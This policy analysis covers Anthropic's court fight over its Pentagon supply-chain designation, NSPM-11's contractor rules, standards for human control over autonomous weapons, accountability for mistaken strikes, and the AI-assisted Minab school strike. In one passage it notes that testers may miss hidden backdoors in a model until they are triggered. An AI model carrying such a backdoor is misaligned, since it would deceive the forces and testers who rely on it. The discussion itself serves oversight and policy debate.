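On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v.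 United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. For now the designation under the 2018 law stands, and Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain.

### Separating the technical claims from the political ones

Both sides mixed claims that engineers can test with claims about who should decide. One way to separate them is to ask whether improving the model would resolve an objection.

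Anthropic objects to using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because it considers the model too unreliable to choose targets. Testers can measure how often Claude chooses wrongly, and the objection should lapse once a later version does well enough. Anthropic is well placed to judge Claude's reliability because it trained the model and has studied its failures. But it knows much less about military operations, and it can't see how military users employ Claude. Concern for its reputation may also make it more cautious than the evidence requires. The Pentagon could have asked for the company's test results and run its own trials.

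A more accurate model would not settle the objection to surveillance. It might collect less data by mistake, but it would also make mass surveillance easier. Whether the law allows too much surveillance is a political question, and a company gains no special authority on it by training a language model.

The Pentagon's fear of interference is also partly technical. Michael at first told the California court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that an installed model does not change and that the company cannot access it. The government then argued that Anthropic might instead tamper with the next version. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new version before use, but the National Academies committee warned that testers may miss some backdoors until something triggers them. The danger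 is real, but it exists with every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

At the appeals hearing in May, Judge Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those remarks support caution about any language model. They also support Anthropic's side of the technical argument, since an unpredictable model is a poor choice for a weapon that selects its own targets.

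The appeals court had a better point about updates, which is that the Pentagon needs new versions of Claude and Anthropic's training choices shape how each one behaves. Deleting a clause from a contract doesn't remove a refusal trained into the model, which stays until the company trains the model again. A ministry should therefore test for unwanted refusals regardless of what the contract allows.

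Apart from the technical claims, the government argues that elected leaders and the officers under them, not company executives, answer for military decisions. If eight suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, a headquarters using their models would have to track eight lists. Anthropic argues that a company may decide what it sells and on what terms, especially where the law does not yet address what the technology can do.

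These positions conflict less than the litigation makes it seem. A government can decide what its forces do without the power to make every company help, provided it can buy elsewhere. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. The harder issue is what the government may do to a company that refuses. If a supplier can lose its other government business by refusing, the next supplier has a reason not to disclose its model's weaknesses, and the Pentagon could lose warnings that its testers need.

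Pentagon officials do expect AI companies to take responsibility in other settings. In June, Michael said that AI companies must be "careful and thoughtful" about their models' potential as weapons, and expressed concern about Anthropic's Mythos, which has strong cyber abilities (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He was talking about models that companies release to others, and could fairly say that military use is different because the government is responsible for it. But a company's knowledge of how its model fails is equally useful in both cases.

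### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

The White House wrote its side of the argument into contract policy. NSPM-11 bans companies from disabling or altering fielded systems without approval, and agencies must enforce the ban through contract clauses ensuring that companies are unable to do so, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

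Officials can check compliance with such a clause without guessing at anyone's motives. A model on the supplier's servers would probably fail because the supplier could cut the connection, while a fixed copy on a government network would probably pass. According to Lin's findings, Anthropic could not alter or shut down an installed copy of Claude, so the version the Pentagon was using already met this requirement.

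The clause should also help testers, because their results stay useful for longer if nobody can change the model without telling them. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can't repair the system overnight unless an official is available to approve the change, so the contract should name one.

NSPM-11 also directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies. Agencies can do so for convenience, without the company being at fault, or for default, which treats the company as having broken the contract and can leave it liable for extra costs. One refusal is presumably not a pattern, but the wording lets officials decide how many refusals make one. An agency could reduce the risk of silencing its suppliers by stating that a documented warning about a model's limits does not count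 towards such a pattern.

The threat to end a contract is more credible when other suppliers are available. Since May 2026, the Pentagon has had eight cleared vendors for its most highly classified networks, up from one. GenAI.mil, which is for unclassified work and is meant for more than 3 million people, began with Google's Gemini in December 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Officials had also planned to add Claude, until the dispute.

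Having eight suppliers makes it less likely that one company's refusal, bankruptcy or security breach will leave the armed forces without a model. It also weakens the claim that a single company's terms amount to a veto. But if a headquarters replaces Claude with Gemini in a planning tool, the earlier test results no longer apply, and staff have to learn what mistakes the new model makes. Pentagon testers need to try the replacement before a dispute forces the change, or the armed forces will have little practical choice of supplier.

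### What legislatures can do

A legislature can refuse to pay for a system or attach conditions to the money. The European Union attached conditions to the European Defence Fund, which has about €8 billion for defence research and development from 2021 to 2027. The fund's rules, which the European Parliament and member governments adopted in 2021, exclude lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes against people. This exclusion is easier to enforce than a general principle because officials have to consider it before they pay. Member states can still develop such weapons with their own money.

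Legislatures can also require reports. Section 3252 requires the Defense Secretary, before excluding a supplier, to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that discussed no milder measures, and Congress did not ask for more. The requirement failed to inform lawmakers, but the missing explanation became one of Judge Lin's reasons for finding the designation unlawful. A precise reporting duty can therefore be useful even when the legislature does not follow up, as long as someone else can take the matter to court.

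Inquiries give legislators expertise they lack. Congress can draw on GAO's auditors, whose October report on Responsible AI depended on access that outsiders don't have. Committees can also question suppliers, but an executive order of 20 November 2026 may make that harder. Crowell & Moring write that federal contractors must now notify the White House and the contracting agency immediately when Congress asks about their communications or work with the executive branch, and must follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. A committee that asks an AI company how its model performed in a military trial may now get only the answer that the Pentagon is willing to release. Some secrecy is reasonable, since executive privilege exists so that officials can get candid advice.

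In Britain, a House of Lords committee spent most of 2023 on an inquiry into AI in weapon systems, taking evidence from officers, engineers, lawyers and companies. It urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined, and such committees have little power to compel it. But it had to give its reasons in public, which allowed critics to challenge them.

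Most members of Parliament cannot examine secret systems in the same way. The Intelligence and Security Committee is the main exception, because its members see classified material about the intelligence agencies. It could ask how GCHQ tests a model and look at the results. But its remit does not cover the Army's weapons, and the prime minister can remove sensitive passages from its reports before the reports reach Parliament.

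## What human control over force consists of

Unlike Britain, the United States has had an official definition of autonomous weapons since 2012, but it has never specified how much human judgment such a weapon needs. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) currently requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many other governments and most campaigners want to require "meaningful human control" instead. The two phrases can lead to different decisions about the same weapon, though people often use them interchangeably.

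### Judgment and control

Judgment is something a person does, while control is a relation between what a person intends and what happens. A commander can think carefully before launching a drone and then lose control of it when the enemy jams the radio. An operator who has a working stop button but never looks at the screen has some control without exercising judgment.

The American standard allows people to exercise their judgment early, for example when they choose the area and launch the weapon. Tan points out that it does not require an operator to control the weapon constantly. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that the standard was vague on purpose, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. A ship's crew with ten seconds to stop a missile cannot approve each interceptor, whereas staff planning next week's strike can examine it for days.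 This is a good reason not to set one level for every weapon, but the vagueness leaves the Pentagon to decide what level is appropriate, usually in private, and outsiders can rarely show that a weapon falls short.

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised "meaningful human control" in 2013. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses the phrase in its call for binding rules, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Supporters generally mean that people must be able to foresee what a weapon will do and limit its effects. Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the others' targets, area, duration and scale of use. A tester could check some of those limits. On its own, "meaningful" is as open to argument as "appropriate" in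 the American phrase.

Diplomats have tried to combine human judgment and human control. A draft UN text refers to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and in September 2025 delegates were still debating what the phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

The main practical difference is that many supporters of meaningful human control want to ban some weapons outright, while the American directive bans none. When the 2023 version came out, Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

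In a recent statement to NOTUS, the Pentagon said it maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is puzzling because a human in the loop, in ordinary usage, approves each engagement, and the directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that need no such approval. The statement is accurate only if the loop includes whoever launched the weapon, in which case it would be true of almost any weapon. Tan found no reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also no direct statement that it has not.

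### A swarm and a scattered formation

The directive has three classes of weapon:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Supervised weapons are a subset of this class.

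A weapon's class depends on both what it can do and how its makers and users intend it to work. Tan gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", which would make it operator-supervised. But in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still makes the final decision on each target, so in practice it has worked as a semi-autonomous weapon.

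Tan also describes a case in which a reconnaissance aircraft spots a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones against it. The swarm seems to be semi-autonomous, because the directive's examples of a specific target group include a "particular formation of enemy tanks". But the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives, and the definitions don't settle whether the drones may search for them one by one.

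Suppose the flight takes ten minutes, so the tanks have had half an hour to move. At 20 kilometres an hour, each could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of the original field, an area of about 314 square kilometres. The commander may have checked the field for civilians but can't have checked every village in that circle. Other tanks may be there, including some the commander never saw and perhaps some belonging to an ally.

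The answer should depend on what the drones do next:

| After the formation scatters, the drones | Most sensible class |
|---|---|
| Follow the same tanks, which sensors have tracked since the operator selected them | Semi-autonomous |
| Turn back, or wait until an operator selects new targets | Semi-autonomous |
| Search for any tank while an operator watches and can call them off | Operator-supervised autonomous |
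| Search for any tank with no radio link | Autonomous |

Enemy tanks are generally lawful targets whether they stand together or apart, and a human pilot sent after them would search for them too. But the pilot can look at a tank and consider whether it came from the formation the commander chose, whether its crew is surrendering and who is standing beside it. With a drone that recognises only "tank", the commander's choice of a particular formation becomes a choice of a type of vehicle.

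The directive already provides part of a solution by requiring a weapon to stop or ask for instructions if it can't finish within the intended time and area. The brigade could set the selection of the formation to expire after, say, 25 minutes, or whenever the sensors lose track of a tank. An enemy could then defeat the swarm by scattering and switching on a jammer. A ministry that finds this unacceptable can build a search mode, but then it should call the swarm autonomous and put it through the senior review.

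Supporters of meaningful human control could disagree about the same swarm. Some would require a new human decision after the formation scatters, while others might accept a search if the commander had limited it to a small stretch of empty desert for ten minutes. Whether they accepted the search would depend more on the limits on area and time than on whether the standard is called "judgment" or "control".

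### Does a person's approval secure control?

Ministries often defend targeting software by pointing out that a person approves every strike. For that approval to secure control, four things must be true:

1. The person understands the recommendation.
2. The person has the time and information to dispute it.
3. The person can stop the action.
4. The person does stop it when it is wrong.

If all four premises hold for every recommendation, no wrong recommendation leads to a strike. A recorded approval does not show that any of them held. Even if each premise holds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones hold, all four hold only about 66 per cent of the time.

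To understand an AI system's recommendation, an officer needs to know what it means, what evidence supports it and when the system tends to be wrong. Nobody can fully trace how a large learned model reached its output, and the officer may see only a box on a map and a rank in a list. But officers have always relied on things they could not explain, such as a radar's circuits or a scout's eyesight. "There is a launcher in this photograph, taken 40 minutes ago" is fairly easy to understand in this sense. "Strike this bridge before that depot" is harder because the ranking also depends on how much weight the software gives to speed, fuel, military value and danger to civilians. An officer who doesn't know those weights doesn't understand the recommendation, even if they can recognise the bridge.

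An officer may have plenty of time to review the software's recommendation and still lack the information to dispute it. If the officer's screen draws on the same outdated database as the software, studying it for an hour won't reveal that a barracks has become a clinic. A new photograph or a call to someone who knows the town might. The officer therefore needs at least one source that does not share the software's errors, and a ministry can provide one more easily for some targets than for others.

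A person's ability to stop an action depends heavily on what happens if they do nothing. If software recommends 100 targets and a tired operator reviews only 70, the other 30 strikes don't happen in a system that requires approval for each one, but they go ahead unchecked in a system that proceeds unless the operator objects. The operator's controls may look much the same in both systems. Armies have reasons to move towards the second system because they are short of people. CSIS reports that a single small strike drone in Ukraine typically needs three to six people, and that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

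Requiring approval for each strike solves this problem only up to the launch. After that, operators may be unable to recall a missile, and jamming may cut the link to a drone. Designers can limit how far and how long a weapon may search, so that it stops by itself when nobody can reach it. This works much better for a drone that can circle or turn back than for a missile seconds from impact. Rank also affects control, because a captain who can click "reject" may still feel unable to do so for the tenth time in an hour while a general waits for targets.

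The fourth premise is the weakest, since experiments have repeatedly found that people follow wrong advice from machines. A ministry can measure how often its own officers do this and train them to do better, but it can't expect them to catch every error. A defender of the software may reply that it can reduce wrong strikes even if officers miss some errors. Suppose a staff working alone would choose 30 wrong targets in 1,000. With the software, it receives 20 wrong recommendations and rejects half, leaving 10. Twenty fewer wrong strikes is a powerful reason to use the software, but this is an argument about accuracy, and the ministry needs test results to support it. It doesn't establish human control, because in the ten remaining cases a person approved the strike without controlling whether it was right.

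### A thousand targets in a day

With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. One person working around the clock would have about 86 seconds to check each of 1,000 targets, but a headquarters can assign many reviewers at once. With 20 working in parallel, each target could get about 29 minutes.

The number 20 is hypothetical, as are the other arrangements below, and small changes to them matter a great deal:

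| Hypothetical arrangement | Average time for each target |
|---|---|
| One officer approves all 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| 20 reviewers at their desks throughout the 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| 20 reviewers in two 12-hour shifts, so 10 at a time | 14 minutes |
| 20 reviewers at their desks, with 500 targets arriving in four hours | 10 minutes during those hours |

If a commander must personally approve every target, adding reviewers doesn't extend the 86 seconds the commander has for each one. The reviewers may have spent half an hour on a target, but the commander mostly has to trust them. A headquarters can avoid this by letting several officers approve strikes, or by sending the commander only the hard cases.

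Reviewers can also spend more time on harder targets. Twenty people working around the clock have 28,800 minutes a day. If they spend 10 minutes on each of 900 simple targets, such as known radar sites in open country, they have more than three hours for each of the other 100. But a wrong target may look simple. A clinic could end up among the 900 if an old record lists it as a barracks with no sign of doubt.

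The pace of strikes may also differ from the pace of decisions. Armed forces can prepare targets for the first day of a war weeks ahead, so some of the 1,000 may have had much longer reviews than this arithmetic implies. But people move and buildings change use after an early review, so the time available for a last check just before the strike matters more than the total review time. Judging whether control was real would require knowing how many reviewers there were, how long they spent on each target, how many targets they rejected and how old the evidence was, none of which can be worked out from the number of strikes.

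### Software that only recommends

The American directive was written for weapons and does not cover software like Maven, and extending it to do so would be awkward. A weapon has a launch, a target area and an end to its attack, so testers can check whether it stayed within its limits. Targeting software runs for months and affects thousands of decisions. It may influence a commander by never showing a less destructive option, and switching it off will not recall a missile that an officer has already ordered.

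The definitions also depend heavily on the word "selected". Suppose software finds a vehicle and ranks it first, an officer accepts it after five seconds, and a guided missile destroys it. The missile counts as semi-autonomous because an operator formally selected its target, even though the software did nearly all the work of selecting. The software doesn't count as a weapon. If the missile had chosen the same vehicle by itself, the Pentagon would have had to treat it as an autonomous weapon.

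CSIS's broader definition of an autonomous weapon would close part of this gap because it covers a command system that launches drones by itself. But it applies only to software that acts without further human intervention, so read literally, it would still exclude the case where the officer takes five seconds to accept. Tan sees a similar problem with AI agents that plan and carry out many steps of an operation, because it is unclear which of the Pentagon's categories they fall into.

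NSPM-11's controllability requirement is a better starting point because, as CSIS notes, it applies to AI systems themselves as well as the weapons they direct. For decision-support software, a ministry could implement it by limiting how many recommendations each reviewer handles in an hour and setting a minimum share of planted errors that reviewers must catch. These standards would apply to a particular headquarters, with its staff and workload, because the same software may be under control in one headquarters but not in another.

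### The overdue directive and the Senate's bill

NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive and requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year after that. The update was still overdue in early December. Tan hopes it will specify how the categories apply to agents and how tightly an operator must define a group of targets, which would help with the scattered tanks.

In his June letter about the revision, Senator Gallego, a Democrat, asked Hegseth six questions and set a deadline of 26 June for answers (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He worried that a hurried revision might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether from weapons or from the "targeting recommendations" of decision-support systems. The current directive does not cover such recommendations. He also asked whether the United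 States briefs allies about autonomous weapons that it fields in their territory or moves through it. Allies need to know the weapons are there to judge how humans control them.

Congress could write the standard into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 that keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and spells out some of what it requires, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Systems would have to:

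- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include ways to intervene or end an action, and fail-safes that permit manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets.

Monitoring data would help a person dispute a recommendation, and the means to intervene would help them stop it from being carried out. Records would let investigators find out later whether the person had understood the recommendation. But these provisions, as Liang describes them, do not limit the pace of approvals or require anyone to measure how often people catch mistakes. Supervision also needs a definition. If it means that an operator must watch throughout an attack, a drone built to work under jamming would not meet the requirement. If watching the launch is enough, the provision adds little to the current directive.

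The draft would also turn the senior review into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would still allow its use in choosing nuclear targets. A separate bill by Senator Gillibrand would have banned AI from choosing those targets. The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

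Writing the standard into law would matter because the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive but needs Congress to change a statute. In the summer of 2026, however, the provisions were still in a committee's draft, and Liang considered their final passage uncertain. The House Armed Services Committee had approved a version that would require the Pentagon to update its directive and mentions many of the same issues, but leaves the details to the department. The two chambers have to agree on one text before any of it can become law.

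The Pentagon has moved ahead by itself with a command for autonomous systems, an idea that also appears in the Senate draft. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon may therefore establish the organisation that will use these weapons before the revised rules for them appear.

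### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In 2023 the UN proposed a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. A group of government experts finished its latest three years of work on 4 September 2026, when it adopted its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. The member states then met in Geneva in November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty.

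Many states wanted a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number at 98, though JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons work by consensus, so a single determined opponent can block a decision.

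*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was cut back over successive drafts. Løvold favours a treaty and is critical of the outcome. A majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. During the last night, this became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three.

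On 21 November the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. They will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended this as a "significant step forward", and it commits Russia and the United States to two more years of drafting. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ICRC's argument is stronger, because the experts already had three years to draft and the countries that opposed a treaty can block one again in 2028.

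Russia is right that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. Commanders already have to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm, but the law does not specify how long a drone may search after its target has scattered, or how many strikes one officer may approve in an hour. A treaty could limit the search time. It would probably not limit the number of approvals, because the UN's working definition covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, and the officer's approval is an intervention.

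Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules must now seek them outside the convention. A group of willing states could write a treaty without giving Russia or the United States a veto, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined. Governments banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions this way, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined either ban.

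## Who answers when the system is wrong

People who argue about a mistaken strike often mean different things by "responsible". A minister can accept responsibility without having committed a crime, and a state can owe compensation even if no court convicts anybody.

Suppose a brigade's target-ranking software recommends a clinic that opened last month in a former barracks. An officer with 18 seconds to check the entry approves it, and a missile kills 12 patients. Five kinds of responsibility could follow:

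| Kind | Who can bear it | What somebody has to show | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Operator, commander, tester, developer or minister | The person could have foreseen the danger and acted differently | Criticism, apology, resignation |
| Criminal liability | The same people, as individuals | An offence, committed with the state of mind the law requires | Prison |
| Command responsibility | Commanders, and ministers with real authority over the forces | Subordinates committed crimes that the superior failed to prevent or punish | Prison |
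| State responsibility | The state | Its forces broke international law | Compensation, a duty to stop |
| Contractual liability | The supplier | The product did not do what the contract promised | Repair, damages, loss of the contract |

The officer probably deserves little moral blame, and the commander who set the pace deserves more. Neither is guilty of a war crime merely because the target was wrong, since the law excuses honest and reasonable mistakes. The state may still have broken the law if its forces could have checked the building and did not. The supplier may owe nothing, because the software correctly applied the no-strike list, as the contract required.

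It is easy to overlook testers when assigning responsibility. A tester who reported more confidence than the trials supported would deserve blame and perhaps discipline, but normally wouldn't have committed a crime unless they did something like falsify results.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander is guilty if they had effective control over subordinates who committed war crimes, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. If only software made the mistake, no subordinate has committed a crime, so a prosecutor would have to find fault in the commander's own orders.

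A state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is found guilty. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which binds the United States, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations where it is due. States often pay without admitting that they broke the law. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, but admitted no legal liability.

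A federal appeals court had already dismissed the families' claims against the US government and the makers of the ship's Aegis combat system in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), because American law bars such claims over combat. Suppliers have some protection outside combat too. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned behind an escape hatch that opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design fault if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

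An AI supplier might struggle to use this defence, because nobody can specify precisely how a learned model will behave. But the duty to warn gives companies a good reason to tell the Pentagon about their models' weaknesses.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning systems can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

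1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. What a learning system does depends on its training and experience, so neither its developers nor its users can fully foresee or control what it does in a particular case.
3. Blaming or punishing the system itself makes no sense.
4. So when such a system does something unforeseen, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

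Matthias argues that engineers lose control of machines in stages. They can in principle work out what a machine will do if they write fixed rules for it. When they train a neural network instead, they choose the data and the method but don't write the rules it ends up with. If the machine keeps learning after delivery, its behaviour also depends on events the engineers never see.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. If the programmers warned the military that the aircraft could make bad choices, they did what they could. The officer who launched it did not order the attack, and the more freely the aircraft chooses its targets, the less fair it seems to blame the officer. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because it can't suffer. Sparrow compares using such weapons to using child soldiers, who can kill but cannot bear full responsibility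 for killing. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because fighting justly requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths.

The argument depends on how much a person has to foresee. Suppose trials show that a drone mistakes one tractor in 200 for a tank, and a commander sends a fleet of these drones over an area with 2,000 tractors. The commander can't know which tractors the drones will attack, but should expect about ten wrong attacks. Launching the fleet is an ordinary human decision by someone who foresees the risk and has complete control over whether to accept it. If the ministry ran no trials, nobody knows the error rate, but whoever chose to field the drone without knowing it is answerable for that choice.

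This reply covers careless fielding, but not the case where a ministry tests a drone thoroughly and uses it within its limits, and the drone still fails in a way no competent tester would have predicted. Perhaps nobody deserves blame then, as when a well-maintained aircraft crashes because of a fault engineers didn't know about. Sparrow could answer that the two cases differ because the drone selected the people it killed, and their families can reasonably ask who decided that their relatives should die. Better testing makes unforeseeable failures rarer, though systems that keep learning in service will produce new ones.

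Commanders also answer for things they can't control in detail. A general cannot watch every soldier, so armies judge the general on training, orders, discipline and the response to reports of abuse. The same standard could apply to AI. A commander would answer for whether the unit had trained on the system, whether the system stayed within its operating envelope, and how the unit responded to the first sign of trouble.

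The comparison between soldiers and machines is imperfect. A soldier who murders a prisoner can stand trial, so the general is responsible in addition to the soldier, but with a machine the general may be the only person responsible. The general also knows a good deal about how soldiers fail but has probably never seen the software's test results. Making commanders answer for AI is fair only if they receive the evidence about its limits and can refuse to use it.

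States can provide redress in the remaining cases, because compensation, an apology and a change of practice do not require a culprit. A government could promise all three in advance for harm caused by its AI systems. But taxpayers fund the compensation, so it gives individual officials little reason to be careful. Redress works best when someone is also personally responsible for the decision to field the system.

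### Blame for the nearest person

Unlike Matthias and Sparrow, who worry that nobody will be left to blame, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the wrong person will be blamed too much. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

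Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who had acted on what the panel showed them.

Both worries can be justified at once. If the blame people fairly deserve doesn't satisfy the public, an institution may be tempted to blame someone unfairly. Military software makes this easier because it can log which officer approved a strike, and at what second, while there may be no record of who decided eight years earlier not to connect two databases. Investigators who begin with the log will find the officer first. They should also ask who set the pace, who wrote the training and who accepted the system's known faults.

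### What NSPM-11 says about accountability

The accountability pillar of NSPM-11, the White House's June 2026 memorandum, keeps military commanders and agency chiefs "responsible and accountable" for meeting "these obligations". The accompanying fact sheet presents this as reinforcing a chain of command running from the American people through the president to the soldier.

Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) reads the clause broadly, as making commanders and agency heads accountable for how their organisations use AI, and calls the result important but incomplete. The wording is narrower, because "these obligations" refers to those in the same paragraph, which concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, civil liberties and privacy. The law firm Crowell & Moring likewise describes the clause as covering Americans' privacy and civil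 liberties.

The clause therefore covers a commander whose AI system wrongly reads Americans' emails, but not one whose system recommends bombing a foreign clinic. The second commander is still accountable under military law and the law of war, but the memorandum adds nothing specific about mistaken strikes.

The White House memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Those policies cover reliability, so an agency could presumably drop a company whose systems keep failing. But the memorandum doesn't say who pays for the harm when a system meets its contract and still contributes to a disaster. It also doesn't require suppliers to report failures they discover.

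The memorandum mentions testers only as the source of standard methods. It doesn't specify who answers if those methods miss a fault, or if an official fields a system over a tester's objection. It defines "AI incident response", which includes analysing malfunctions and fixing them, but none of its published orders uses the term, though the classified annex may. Like most presidential orders, it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

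Agencies could fill much of this gap themselves by recording which official accepted each known risk in a system, and on what evidence. They would also record the tester's objection, so that a later inquiry could tell whether a fault had been missed or knowingly accepted.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission, which published its findings on 17 September, identified the weapon as an American Tomahawk cruise missile and found that two munitions hit the school a short time apart. The second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first.

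There is no final count of the dead. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the UN mission's figure as 157, including 123 children, while YAC News gives at least 156. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* puts the toll at 156, including more than 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to an Associated Press story in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Türk gave the same number in March, calling it "reported", in OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026).

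Satellite images and other public evidence show that the school building stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and was once inside the base's perimeter. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports an Amnesty analysis that found a wall went up between them at some point from 2013 to 2016. Just Security adds that the watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school had also been online for years.

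### How the school became a target

Most of the evidence about how the Americans chose the target comes from anonymous officials. Bloomberg published the fullest account in September, drawing on Pentagon officials familiar with the internal investigation. Kalinin (2026) summarises it in *Удар США по школе в Иране*, written for the Ukrainian magazine Focus.

On this account, American military intelligence had for years listed the site as belonging to the Revolutionary Guards, and nobody corrected the entry. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main military database, which planners used to choose targets. The Maven Smart System then recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, according to EconoTimes' summary of the same investigation.

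Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to find outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

CNN's sources described a more deliberate failure. Three of them said officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that officials told CNN senior commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike.

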